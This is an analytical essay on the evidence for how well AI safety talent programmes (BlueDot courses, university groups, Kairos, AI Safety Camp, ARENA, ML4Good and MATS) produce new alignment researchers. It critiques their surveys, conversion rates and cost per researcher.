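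A video could also recruit researchers cheaply without anyone noticing. If one view in a million led to a new researcher, the *AI 2027* video would have added about nine, at roughly $18,000 each, and a survey of viewers would almost certainly include none of them.

### Does writing create interest or find it?

One interpretation is that writing first interests people in the field and programmes later recruit them. Kidd's history fits this well, since years passed between his reading at school and his first course. Bergal speculates that many people engage with the ideas online in a detached way until an event, especially one in person, makes them take a change of career seriously. Organisations do try to build on readers' interest. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* is a sign-up page that offers readers of the 2025 book a newsletter and points them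 to the Center's own textbook. If this interpretation is right, surveys that credit programmes understate the influence of books.

The other interpretation is that books and online writing mostly reach people who were already inclined toward the subject. Two people in Bergal's career accounts were worried about advanced AI before they encountered the field. Kaufman knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it mattered how it went. A teenager who finishes a 2,000-page novel about scientific reasoning is already unusual and might have come to alignment another way.

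But a book that only reaches such people can still have an effect. Max had no idea that anyone was working on the problem. For someone like him, learning that the field exists could matter more than any argument about why AI is dangerous. The book would make little difference only if he were likely to hear of the field soon anyway, which was much less likely in 2012 than in 2026, when AI is constantly in the news. So testimony from people who read Yudkowsky as teenagers may overstate how much the same books would affect a teenager today.

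The cleanest test would be to offer books to a random half of a group of promising students and follow everyone for several years. A trial that measured only careers would need roughly 4,700 students in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% in the fraction who became alignment researchers. Applications to an introductory course are more common and would show up sooner. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in the fraction who applied would take only about 600 students in each half, so a project on the scale of the 2019 grant could have tested this by also following an equal number of students who got no book.

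If the grant's books reached Kyiv, an easier check would be to compare the later careers of the 2019 contestants with those of the 2018 contestants, who got none. With around 200 contestants a year, this comparison could rule out a very large effect but not a modest one.

Courses and fellowships could ask applicants what they had read, when they read it, and whether they were already worried about AI at the time. If applications jumped after a popular book or video, and most of the new applicants had never thought about the subject before, that would suggest the book or video had recruited people who would not otherwise have applied. If most of them had been worried for years, or if the jump were followed by an equally large dip below the usual number, the book or video would mainly have brought forward applications that were coming anyway.

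## What do reading groups, introductory courses and university groups lead to?

People who want to go further than books and videos often join an introductory course or a reading group. Participants usually read a few articles or papers each week and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator. Many courses end with participants doing a project of their own. BlueDot Impact's courses took about five hours a week for two to three months in early 2024, according to its *Who we are*. Getting people to do the reading is harder than getting them to sign up. In 2022 the student groups at Harvard and MIT held longer meetings, with food, where everyone did the reading, and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still has no homework.

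The course that these groups adapted began in Cambridge, England, in 2021. Jamie Bernardi ran a reading group there on technical papers, and newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion. Dewi Erwan set out to fix this with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who designed a curriculum for beginners. This became the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals. Erwan and Bernardi ran the second round in early 2022, and that August the team founded BlueDot Impact to keep running the courses.

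BlueDot has since grown much larger. By 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. It now teaches AI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity in courses of 25 to 40 hours, taken in one intensive week or spread over several, so a BlueDot graduate in 2026 may never have studied alignment in any depth.

### The class of 2022

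BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which Erwan posted on its blog in May 2024, provides the most detailed evidence on what such a course leads to. BlueDot offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the CVs and career plans in their applications, it estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety.

Two years later, BlueDot searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs that each person was doing work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. It found 123 people working more or less full time on AI safety and reported this as 37%, although 123 out of the 342 people who received an offer is 36%. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so some of the 123 may have come to very few sessions.

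The 123 would be about a tenth of the roughly 1,000 people who 80,000 Hours estimates were working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025, which is a lot for one course. Beginners in 2022 had few other ways to study alignment with a group, so the course may have taught a large share of the field's newcomers. But BlueDot used a broad category, any work motivated by AI safety, and doesn't report how many of the 123 were doing alignment research.

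Apart from the 18 people who were already in the field, there were 105 newcomers, whom BlueDot divided according to their original applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had done no career planning. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, considered the survey responses, and concluded that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course. In the conclusion of the same post, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

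The estimate of 20 could easily be too high. All 20 were curious enough about alignment to apply for a course on it. Over the next two years ChatGPT came out, the number of safety jobs grew quickly, and new training programmes opened, so some of them would probably have entered the field without the course. The survey responses are weak evidence against this, because people who enjoyed a course and now like their job may give the course too much credit. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 20 responded.

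The total could also be too low, because it includes none of the 85. Many students who want to enter a field end up doing something else. If one in five of the 85 would have given up without the course, counting them would add 17 people and nearly double the total. Some of the 85 may also have been less committed than they sounded, since applicants had a reason to say they were interested in a safety career when they wanted a place.

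It would help a great deal to know how many of the 342 had expressed no interest in a safety career. If 40 had, then half of them changed direction, which would be extraordinary for a part-time reading course. If 150 had, then 13% changed direction, and the general surge of interest in AI might account for much of that.

Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual" (quoted in Thomas-Walters, 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*). No one can know what a given participant would have done without the course, but BlueDot could learn something about its average effect by comparing participants with the 108 applicants it turned down. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on the whole, so a gap between the groups would tend to overstate the effect. A small gap would be more informative, since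 it would make a large effect hard to believe. Thomas-Walters found no published comparison of this kind from any of the 17 programmes she audited.

I would not treat 20 as more than a rough central guess.

The evidence would also fit 5 or 40 additional people, and 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot made its alumni about 10% more likely to join the field would give 12. The course still looks cheap. It cost about £150,000, or £440 a student, so even if it added only five people, it cost £30,000 for each of them, well below a year's pay at most safety organisations.

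### A quarter within six months

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact's home page had a newer claim that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role. The term might include a research post at a safety lab, a policy internship, a biosecurity job or even one of BlueDot's own grants, which pay people $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field.

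Who counts as a graduate also matters. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants in the alignment course that began that month attended session 8 and 50% completed a project. If only people who complete a project graduate, 25% of graduates could be as little as 12.5% of participants. BlueDot also does not say which years and courses the 25% figure covers, how it found out what people were doing, or whether it left out those who already had such a role.

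Its other figures don't help much, because each one measures something different:

| Published | People counted | Out of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, by BlueDot | 123 working roughly full time on AI safety | 342 offered a place in 2022 | 36% |
| 2025, in a BlueDot job advert | About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 trained | 20% |
| 2026, by 80,000 Hours | Nearly 1,000 in full-time AI safety jobs | More than 7,000 reached | 14% |
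| November 2026, by BlueDot | Not given | Graduates, number not given | 25% |

The BlueDot Impact advert and the 80,000 Hours guide both count about 1,000 people who found work in the field, even though BlueDot reached some 2,000 more people between the two publications. Unless almost none of those 2,000 found such work, the two figures must use different definitions, so the percentages can't show whether the courses are getting better or worse at producing researchers. The share who find work in the field would probably fall as BlueDot grows, because before 2023 it did no marketing and participants came by word of mouth, often from circles where people already discussed AI risk.

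### What the Harvard group counted

A quarter of respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey named a university group among their main influences, a figure organisers often cite. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026) uses it as evidence that groups are "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent", and notes that only 37 of the top 100 US universities have one. But the survey measured the share of respondents who credited groups, and judging reliability requires knowing what proportion of group members go on to work in AI safety.

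Harvard's group, one of the best known, began in spring 2022. That autumn, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew out of a weekly meeting of about 15 students. More than 230 people applied to their introductory course and about 130 enrolled. About 60 of those were still attending when the organisers wrote their update. The groups advertised alignment as an interesting technical problem more than as a moral cause, and nearly all the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. The groups also ran two retreats with guests from AI companies and safety organisations, and matched 20 students with research mentors.

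The organisers counted applications and attendance, and reported that several people at each retreat felt much more likely to pursue AI safety careers. It was too early to count how many had done so. The organisers also learned that many participants liked the interpretability material best, but it came in weeks 7 and 8, and many others had dropped out before then.

Both groups later became expensive to run by the standards of student clubs. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a $1.17 million grant for their operating costs.

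*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, lists more than 24 papers and governance works that members had released since June. About ten are clearly alignment research, including four papers on how models resist or fail to resist attacks, four on interpretability, and one on models that tamper with their own rewards. Most of the others are about AI policy or the general behaviour of models, but three are about MRI scans.

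Samuel Marks and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, who had already reached postdoctoral level, worked on nine of the publications between them. Marks had organised the introductory course in 2022, so his papers are poor evidence of how the course affected its students. Some of the undergraduates' work is a stronger sign of early productivity. For example, Rowan Wang, who is due to graduate in 2027, contributed to two major papers on making language models harder to misuse. But the group acknowledges that many members arrive "equipped to contribute", and it doesn't separate them from those it trained.

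### Fifteen placements at Georgia Tech

The student group at Georgia Tech has published more about the people who don't stay involved. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimated that over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members in 2024–25 had taken its introductory course, but that fewer than 20% of those who took the course became engaged members. An organiser who looked only at engaged members would therefore miss most of the people who took the course.

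The following year was much better. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members obtained "paid fellowships & full-time roles", and call the year an outlier. The group admitted about 170 people to its technical and policy courses. Technical sections ended at around half their starting size, and policy sections at around 85%.

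It is unclear how many of the 15 went into alignment research. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative lists destinations without saying how many people went to each. MATS, the Anthropic fellowship and Meta's alignment team suggest technical work, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute suggest policy, and others, such as the Pivotal fellowship, could be either. The list also mixes jobs with fellowships that last a few months. One of the group's three main success stories, Parv, did a fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which is a valuable job but not a research post. Another, Glenn, was already doing research when the organisers met him, and later went through MATS and began setting up an organisation.

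Some of the 15 had joined in earlier years, so dividing 15 by 170 to get a yield of about 9% would be misleading. The organisers also write that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on. They recommend concentrating on such people through one-to-one meetings, and their attempts to help the rest mostly failed. The group organised and mentored six research projects, and the organisers expected two to produce something publishable. They also encouraged course graduates to develop projects and approach outside mentors, but nobody went on to pursue a project.

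A much smaller group measured directly whether its course changed people's minds. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe their first year at the University of British Columbia, 2024–25. At the first and last sessions of the autumn course, participants rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers changed little between the start, with 22 responses, and the end, with 16. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match the two sets of answers, and even a small rise could have come from the least interested people leaving. About seven former participants in the group's activities now work in AI safety, though Josh had expected more. With so few responses, the survey can't rule out that the course changed one or two careers, which might be enough to justify a cheap student group.

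### Kairos and its 80 people

Kairos, founded in 2024, now supports many of these groups. Open Philanthropy closed its university group funding programme and handed over funding for most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos also runs SPAR, which matches newcomers with research mentors, and the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops. In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

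In the announcement, Kairos cites a "shallow retrospective" that found around 80 past participants in its programmes in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. Staff collected the records of all past participants and had an AI agent search for those now working full time in AI safety. They then checked each match by hand and kept only people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety or policy. Eighty is a plausible minimum, because the manual check would remove false matches but would not find people the agent missed.

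Kairos's count of 80 is less useful as a measure of what university groups produce. Kairos doesn't break it down by programme or type of work, so we can't tell how many of the 80 do alignment research. It also doesn't give the number of past participants, and SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round. Pathfinder, the Kairos programme for university groups, trains the students who run them, so ordinary members who never joined another Kairos programme probably don't appear in the records.

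Thomas-Walters writes that Kairos raised the $50 million on the basis of this retrospective. The announcement doesn't say how much weight Coefficient Giving put on it, and the funder may have had private evidence. A commenter from MATS said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and expected it had done the same for other large grantees.

Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their careers mainly to its programmes. It gives three reasons: it reaches people early, many of them had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after. It hasn't published the survey results. The absence of other programmes is also weak evidence that Kairos made the difference, because people can become interested through books, friends or the news. Kairos reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in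 six months, and that many applicants said recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had triggered their interest. If one of those applicants does a SPAR project and then gets a safety job, Kairos will record them as having had contact with no other programme, even though the news brought them to SPAR.

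## What do research camps and technical bootcamps add?

Someone who has finished a reading course knows the main arguments about alignment but may never have trained a neural network or tested an idea of their own. Research camps give such people a project, and technical bootcamps teach them the engineering. The most detailed evidence on either format is a January 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research. They estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

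### How the two formats work

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and is now a part-time online programme. A research lead proposes a project, and the organisers help narrow it down. The lead then interviews applicants and chooses a team, which works on the project for about three months. People can take part from any time zone, alongside a job or degree. Leads don't have to be established researchers. One of the organisers says that the camp sets a much lower bar for leads than MATS does for mentors, which makes the camp easy to expand but means that some leads are learning alongside their teams. SPAR also offers part-time projects under a mentor.

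Bootcamps are shorter and more intense. Redwood Research's MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp) taught programmers to build and examine the kinds of models alignment researchers study. ARENA trains research engineers in London, about 30 at a time. ML4Good runs residential bootcamps in several countries. Its technical programme borrows from ARENA's and adds some governance to help participants choose between the two fields. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by a participant in the March 2024 UK bootcamp, describes ten days of activities, with most days running from 9am to 9pm. By 2026 ML4Good had shortened the format to eight days and offered separate technical and governance tracks, with all costs paid.

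The programmes also differ in how selective they are. In 2024, 222 people applied to join teams at AI Safety Camp, and the ninth camp had 130 participants besides the leads, so more than half got in. A typical ML4Good bootcamp receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts 20, or roughly one in seven. If both programmes produced alignment researchers at the same rate, admissions would probably explain less of the camp's success, although people who volunteer for three months of unpaid or barely paid research are already a self-selected group.

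### From 101 participants to eight new researchers

Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 people who attended camps 4 to 6, held between 2020 and 2022. They chose these camps because enough time had passed for later work to appear, and because all three were online, which made them more alike than the earlier in-person camps were.

They first looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. This left 21 of the 101 (20.8%), which they treated as an optimistic figure. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly turned towards AI safety because of the camp.

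Leaving out the camp projects was sensible, since otherwise every team that finished a paper would have counted as a success. The second step is harder to defend. It would exclude a doctoral student in machine learning whom the camp persuaded to work on safety, which makes the camp look worse, and include a mathematics undergraduate who had been set on alignment for years, which makes it look better. Nobody knows which error is larger. The count also misses unpublished work and anyone from the sixth camp who needed more than about a year and a half to publish.

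Many participants had already done some research. Sixty-seven of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. Only 21 of those 48 were new in the sense described above, so the other 27 had presumably published before the camp or only through their camp project.

The second source was a survey of the 249 participants from all the camps, of whom 24 replied. Four of the 24 (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight (33.3%) said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to answer such a survey, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated the rate if the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, which is 1.6% (four of 249).

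That assumption is too harsh even by the evaluators' evidence, because the eight people they found by tracing would alone make up 3.2% of the 249. But the true figure could still be below 1.6%, since the four could be wrong about what they would have done without the camp. The report also has a small inconsistency, since elsewhere it gives five as the number of respondents who called the camp pivotal.

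Holton, who did the investigation, considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and put a range of 5–10% around it, with 70% confidence, for a camp run as it then was. Holton didn't use a formula, but the range is close to what chance alone would justify, because eight successes among 101 people give a 70% confidence interval of about 5% to 11%. The range is therefore too narrow to also cover mistakes about whether the eight changed direction because of the camp, which is a much larger source of doubt. A range of perhaps 2–15% would fit the evidence better.

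Even the low end would be a real achievement for a part-time programme. Holton had expected virtually all the participants to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their research careers to the camp.

### The cost of each new researcher

To turn the conversion rate into a price, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. If the camp spends $60,000 and converts 10% of them, it pays $6,000 for each of ten new researchers. If it spends $300,000 and converts 5%, it pays $60,000 for each of five. The same sum can be done for every rate in the assessment:

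| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 first published afterwards | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | Top of the estimated range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 plausibly changed direction | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| 5% | Bottom of the estimated range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, if no non-respondent was converted | $37,400 | $186,800 |

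The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the cheap camp's cost with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp's cost with the high one. This assumes that spending five times as much doubles the conversion rate, which the data don't test. Without that assumption, the range is $6,000 to $60,000.

The two budgets would also fund different camps. When the organisers were raising money for the tenth camp, their cheapest plan cost $58,000. It would pay two organisers for four months to get the projects started, with no continuing support for teams and no stipends. The normal version cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. A conversion rate measured on the 2020 to 2022 camps might not hold for a camp whose organisers leave once the teams have formed.

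Neither budget includes the participants' time, which for some projects could be worth more than the organisers' salaries. A critic estimated that one camp team spent 24 person-weeks on a post about limiting how hard an AI system optimises. A member of the team replied that it was closer to 12 to 15, and that they had spent much of that time learning because they were beginners. The budgets also leave out the organisers' unpaid work. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had paid for earlier camps, the organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it, and two of them ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

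For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated from the Long-Term Future Fund's records that a year of grant-funded training for a newcomer cost about $53,000, and a year's work by an AI safety researcher about $80,000. They tentatively concluded that a funder would do slightly better to create a new researcher for a rounded-up $40,000 than to pay an existing one for a year. Kidd, of MATS, called this a false equivalence because a new researcher still needs a salary and, in his view, someone experienced to learn from. The $40,000 does cover only the start of a career, so the camp is a bargain mainly when somebody else, such as a university or a company, pays for the research that follows.

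### The evaluators' ties to the camp

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb for $10,000. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this and described Holton's investigation as independent, but both directors and two of the camp's organisers could comment on the draft.

The assessment also presents Leech as typical of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, so one of those four or five people was a director of the firm doing the evaluation. If the correct number is four, excluding him would lower the lowest estimate from 1.6% to 1.2%. The main estimate would not change, because it is based on the people Holton traced.

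The camp also needed a good result more than most programmes do. Kidd believes it commissioned the study because its fundraising had largely failed, and that richer programmes had little reason to pay for one. But the published version includes the 1.6% figure and the arithmetic behind the $60,000 figure, which an evaluator trying to flatter the camp could easily have left out.

### Who the new researchers were

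The assessment names several people, with their jobs as of January 2024. Among the eight whose direction plausibly changed, Fabien Roger, at Redwood Research, was typical, and Alex Mallen, at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, seemed to have had the most impact. Leech was doing a doctorate in AI at Bristol. Of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo Research, seemed to have had the most impact. Holton and Yagudin credited the camp with a smaller role in the career of Rai Pokorny, who had moved from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

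Bushnaq says the sixth camp got him into the field, that its research still influenced Apollo's work, and that no other formal programme he knew of could have replaced it for him. This is better evidence than a ticked box on a survey because he considered the alternatives. He might still have entered the field through an informal route, such as an online research community.

The camp's organisers found six alumni working at Apollo, including both co-founders, so the camp as well as MATS could claim some credit for Apollo. They also listed dozens of jobs held by alumni of all the camps, at places including DeepMind, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the list counts positions, so one person who did an internship and later got a job could appear twice, and it includes founding training programmes as well as doing research.

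### Does counting researchers miss what matters?

Holton and Yagudin counted a researcher with one minor paper the same as one who started a new line of work. They said they had left judgments of quality for later work, because experts often can't agree on how much a piece of research contributes to safety or whether it mostly makes AI more capable.

The critics who commented on the report still wanted some adjustment. One suggested comparing the camp with other programmes using a cost-effectiveness model from the Center for AI Safety, which measures quality-adjusted years of research. Holton made a first attempt, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten such years of work after discounting for time. That gives 333 quality-adjusted years per $1 million.

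A commenter replied that this was far too generous. In the model, an engineer counts for a tenth as much as a scientist, and work is worth 20% less for each year it is delayed, so even an endless career is worth only five years of work done today. Holton agreed and revised the estimate, counting ten years of work as about 4.5, assuming that half the new researchers would be scientists, and ignoring the engineers. The result was about 75 years per $1 million, or roughly half that if people took three years to enter the field.

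Adjusting for job titles and for how long the work would take to arrive cut the estimate by a factor of about nine. These corrections were not based on any assessment of the research itself. Valuing an engineer at a tenth of a scientist is a guess, and a poor one for projects that stall for lack of good engineering.

A few people may also account for most of the benefit. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes expects that the best three participants in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If AI Safety Camp is similar, its value depends much more on whether it changed the careers of people like Bushnaq and Mallen than on whether the total was five or ten.

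Some of the camp's research was itself influential. Its organisers credit alumni with the paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, which is about AI systems that competently pursue a different goal from the one their training was meant to instil. Outside grants to projects that continued after the camp totalled about $600,000. The median funded project initially got $20,000, and some got over $100,000.

The camp may also produce research leads, who are harder to find than people who can carry out a project. Kidd reports that several MATS alumni credit AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them learn to lead research, and he thought Arb's assessment should have counted this. An established researcher who became better at supervising others would add nothing to Arb's total, because the evaluators assumed that established researchers got no lasting benefit from the camp. Holton replied that the evaluators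 had left out whatever they couldn't measure well to keep the estimate conservative, which it probably is on this point.

Another alumnus thought the main benefit of the in-person camps, for him, was the social encouragement to attempt research at all. He guessed that about a quarter of his cohort needed this encouragement, and he thought it worked far better face to face. Holton's main estimate comes only from online camps, so it could easily understate the effect of the early in-person camps. Those camps also attracted unusually committed people, at a time when few others had heard of the subject, so a higher success rate among them wouldn't show that the camps had a larger effect.

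### What the bootcamps have measured

A bootcamp may succeed by helping slow programmers who are already interested in alignment become faster, even if it persuades nobody new to enter the field. Counting new researchers, as Arb did, would miss this benefit. Better measures would be what participants can build before and after the bootcamp, and how soon they find somewhere to use those skills.

ARENA's organisers have published evaluations of individual rounds. In *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, Li, JamesH and Fox (2024) assessed the fourth round against four success criteria of their own and argued that ARENA is a cost-effective way to expand the AI safety research community. Organisers can measure participants' progress during the course quite well, but cost-effectiveness is much harder to show because it also depends on how many of the roughly 30 capable engineers would have taught themselves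 the same material anyway.

Redwood ran two small bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX, the second on interpretability. Seven of the 329 respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named them, which gives a rough idea of their share and is a respectable result for programs that small.

ML4Good has published more than most programmes about how it evaluates itself. In 2026 it released an impact assessment that it had earlier used in a funding application. The assessment includes the response rate of the alumni survey, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, and a cost per outcome that covers all of the programme's expenses. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before surveying the alumni, which made it harder to pick whichever measure turned out best. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to include one for its next cohort.

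A low survey response rate can leave the placement rate of a programme like this very uncertain. Suppose 100 of 200 alumni answer a survey and 30 of them have found work in AI safety. The placement rate is 30% if the alumni who didn't answer did equally well, but only 15% if none of them found such work. ML4Good makes participants agree in advance to complete its follow-up surveys, which should narrow the range.

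An ML4Good bootcamp for 20 people costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per place. Good Ventures lists a grant to ML4Good of £709,496 over two years. Spread over a dozen bootcamps a year, that is nearly £30,000 each, a little more than the average cost. If ML4Good converted people at the rate Holton estimated for AI Safety Camp, each additional person in the field would cost between €15,000 and €30,000. Some of them would go into governance, so the cost per additional alignment researcher would be higher.

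But there is little reason to expect the same rate. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events with a university group, and who want to move faster towards a fellowship, a job or a project. Most of them don't need persuading that the field matters. The participant who described the 2024 bootcamp left with new contacts and a specific plan for contributing, which they had lacked before. For someone like that, the bootcamp might mainly save a year of uncertainty.

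Some participants use these programmes to prepare for a mentored fellowship. Among more than 600 alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 13 had done both SPAR and MATS, nine both AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven both ARENA and MATS.

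## What have mentored research fellowships produced?

For many newcomers, a mentored fellowship is their first chance to do alignment research full time. MATS, the largest, had 631 alumni by late summer 2026, about as many people as McAleese estimated were working in technical AI safety a year earlier. According to MATS, 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, though it doesn't say how it defines or counts such work. A 2024 survey covers what alumni do in much more detail, but it includes only the first four cohorts, and fewer than half of those alumni replied.

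### From application to extension

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more broad research areas, called tracks, and later apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left 1,991. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and 804 people went on to choose streams. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189 whom they would consider taking. MATS made offers to 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants.

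How a fellow gets a project depends on the stream. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a "megastream" that pooled mentors from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere. Dozens of researchers pitched projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow worked on an assigned project, and the person who had pitched it was the main mentor. In other streams, the mentor sets the direction in advance, or the mentor and fellow work it out together.

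Fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled projects. Fellows usually write a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026). MATS selects them based on their mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of their work so far. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. So although MATS advertises a fellowship of about three months, a typical fellow now gets closer to a year of paid research.

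The programme has also grown quickly. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported 63 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows) and 20 mentors in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS went from two cohorts a year to three in 2026, and the first autumn cohort finished on 4 December. That cohort had new tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations, so the number of alumni is becoming a worse guide to the number of alignment researchers. However, 107 of the 126 people offered places for summer 2026 had applied to the track for experimental work on AI models.

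### What 72 alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD.

The table gives the main results, with a worst case in which nobody who failed to reply had the same outcome.

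| Outcome | Respondents | Worst case for all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 22% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 13% |
| Either of these | 78% | 36% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% | 31% |

The worst case is surely much too pessimistic. MATS told a reader who asked for more detail about jobs that it was separately researching where every alumnus had ended up, since this is usually public. It has since reported that 80% of all alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. If that figure came from looking people up, those who didn't answer the survey can't have done much worse than those who did.

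A bigger problem is that the categories are broad. Descriptions of current work that MATS called representative included the first year of a doctorate at Oxford, a project at AI Safety Camp, and a postdoc on other topics with some thinking about alignment in the evenings. "Independent" research is especially hard to interpret because it would include both an established researcher with a grant and a good agenda and someone filling the months between job applications. One respondent had spent years applying for any safety position that fitted their circumstances, had found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that they would add anything.

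The job figures suggest that quite a few alumni were still looking for a job. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If those who gave no details did equally well, about 25 of the 72 respondents had accepted an offer. Others may have got jobs through their mentors without a formal hiring process.

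The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% of respondents had written. These posts can range from important alignment research to a weekend's notes, so the 68% figure measures activity more than quality.

MATS also asked respondents what would have happened to these publications without the programme, and 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. Combining these answers may overstate the result, because someone who says "possibly" might put the chance at one in five. Fewer respondents said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), or that it had made the work much better (8%).

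Even a confident "probably" from respondents would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Mentors propose many of the projects, so a fellow's exact paper often couldn't have appeared without the fellowship. A funder would care more about whether the fellow would have written something equally good in a doctorate or another programme, which respondents may not have considered.

Alumni were clearer about what they got from the programme day to day. 82% said their peers had been the most valuable part or a significant part, compared with 72% for mentorship. This makes sense, because a fellow who sees a mentor for an hour a week spends far more time with other fellows. Through the programme, 63% had met a research collaborator, but 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about. The mentors who helped least tended to be short of time or new to mentoring.

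The stipend mattered less to some of them. In summer 2023 it was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents would have attended without it. MATS cut its hourly rate from $40 to $30 for the following winter after hearing from alumni. It has since raised the stipend, and fellows in winter 2027 will get $6,400 a month.

### Complaints and second thoughts

When asked in the 2024 survey whether MATS had made any outcome worse, many people said no, but several described what they had given up. A former machine learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another respondent would probably have spent the time learning to code. A doctoral student's relationship with their supervisor had suffered slightly because the student had gone away to do something unrelated to the thesis.

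One respondent probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the good. A count of extra alignment researchers would still include them, even though their career change may not have been a success.

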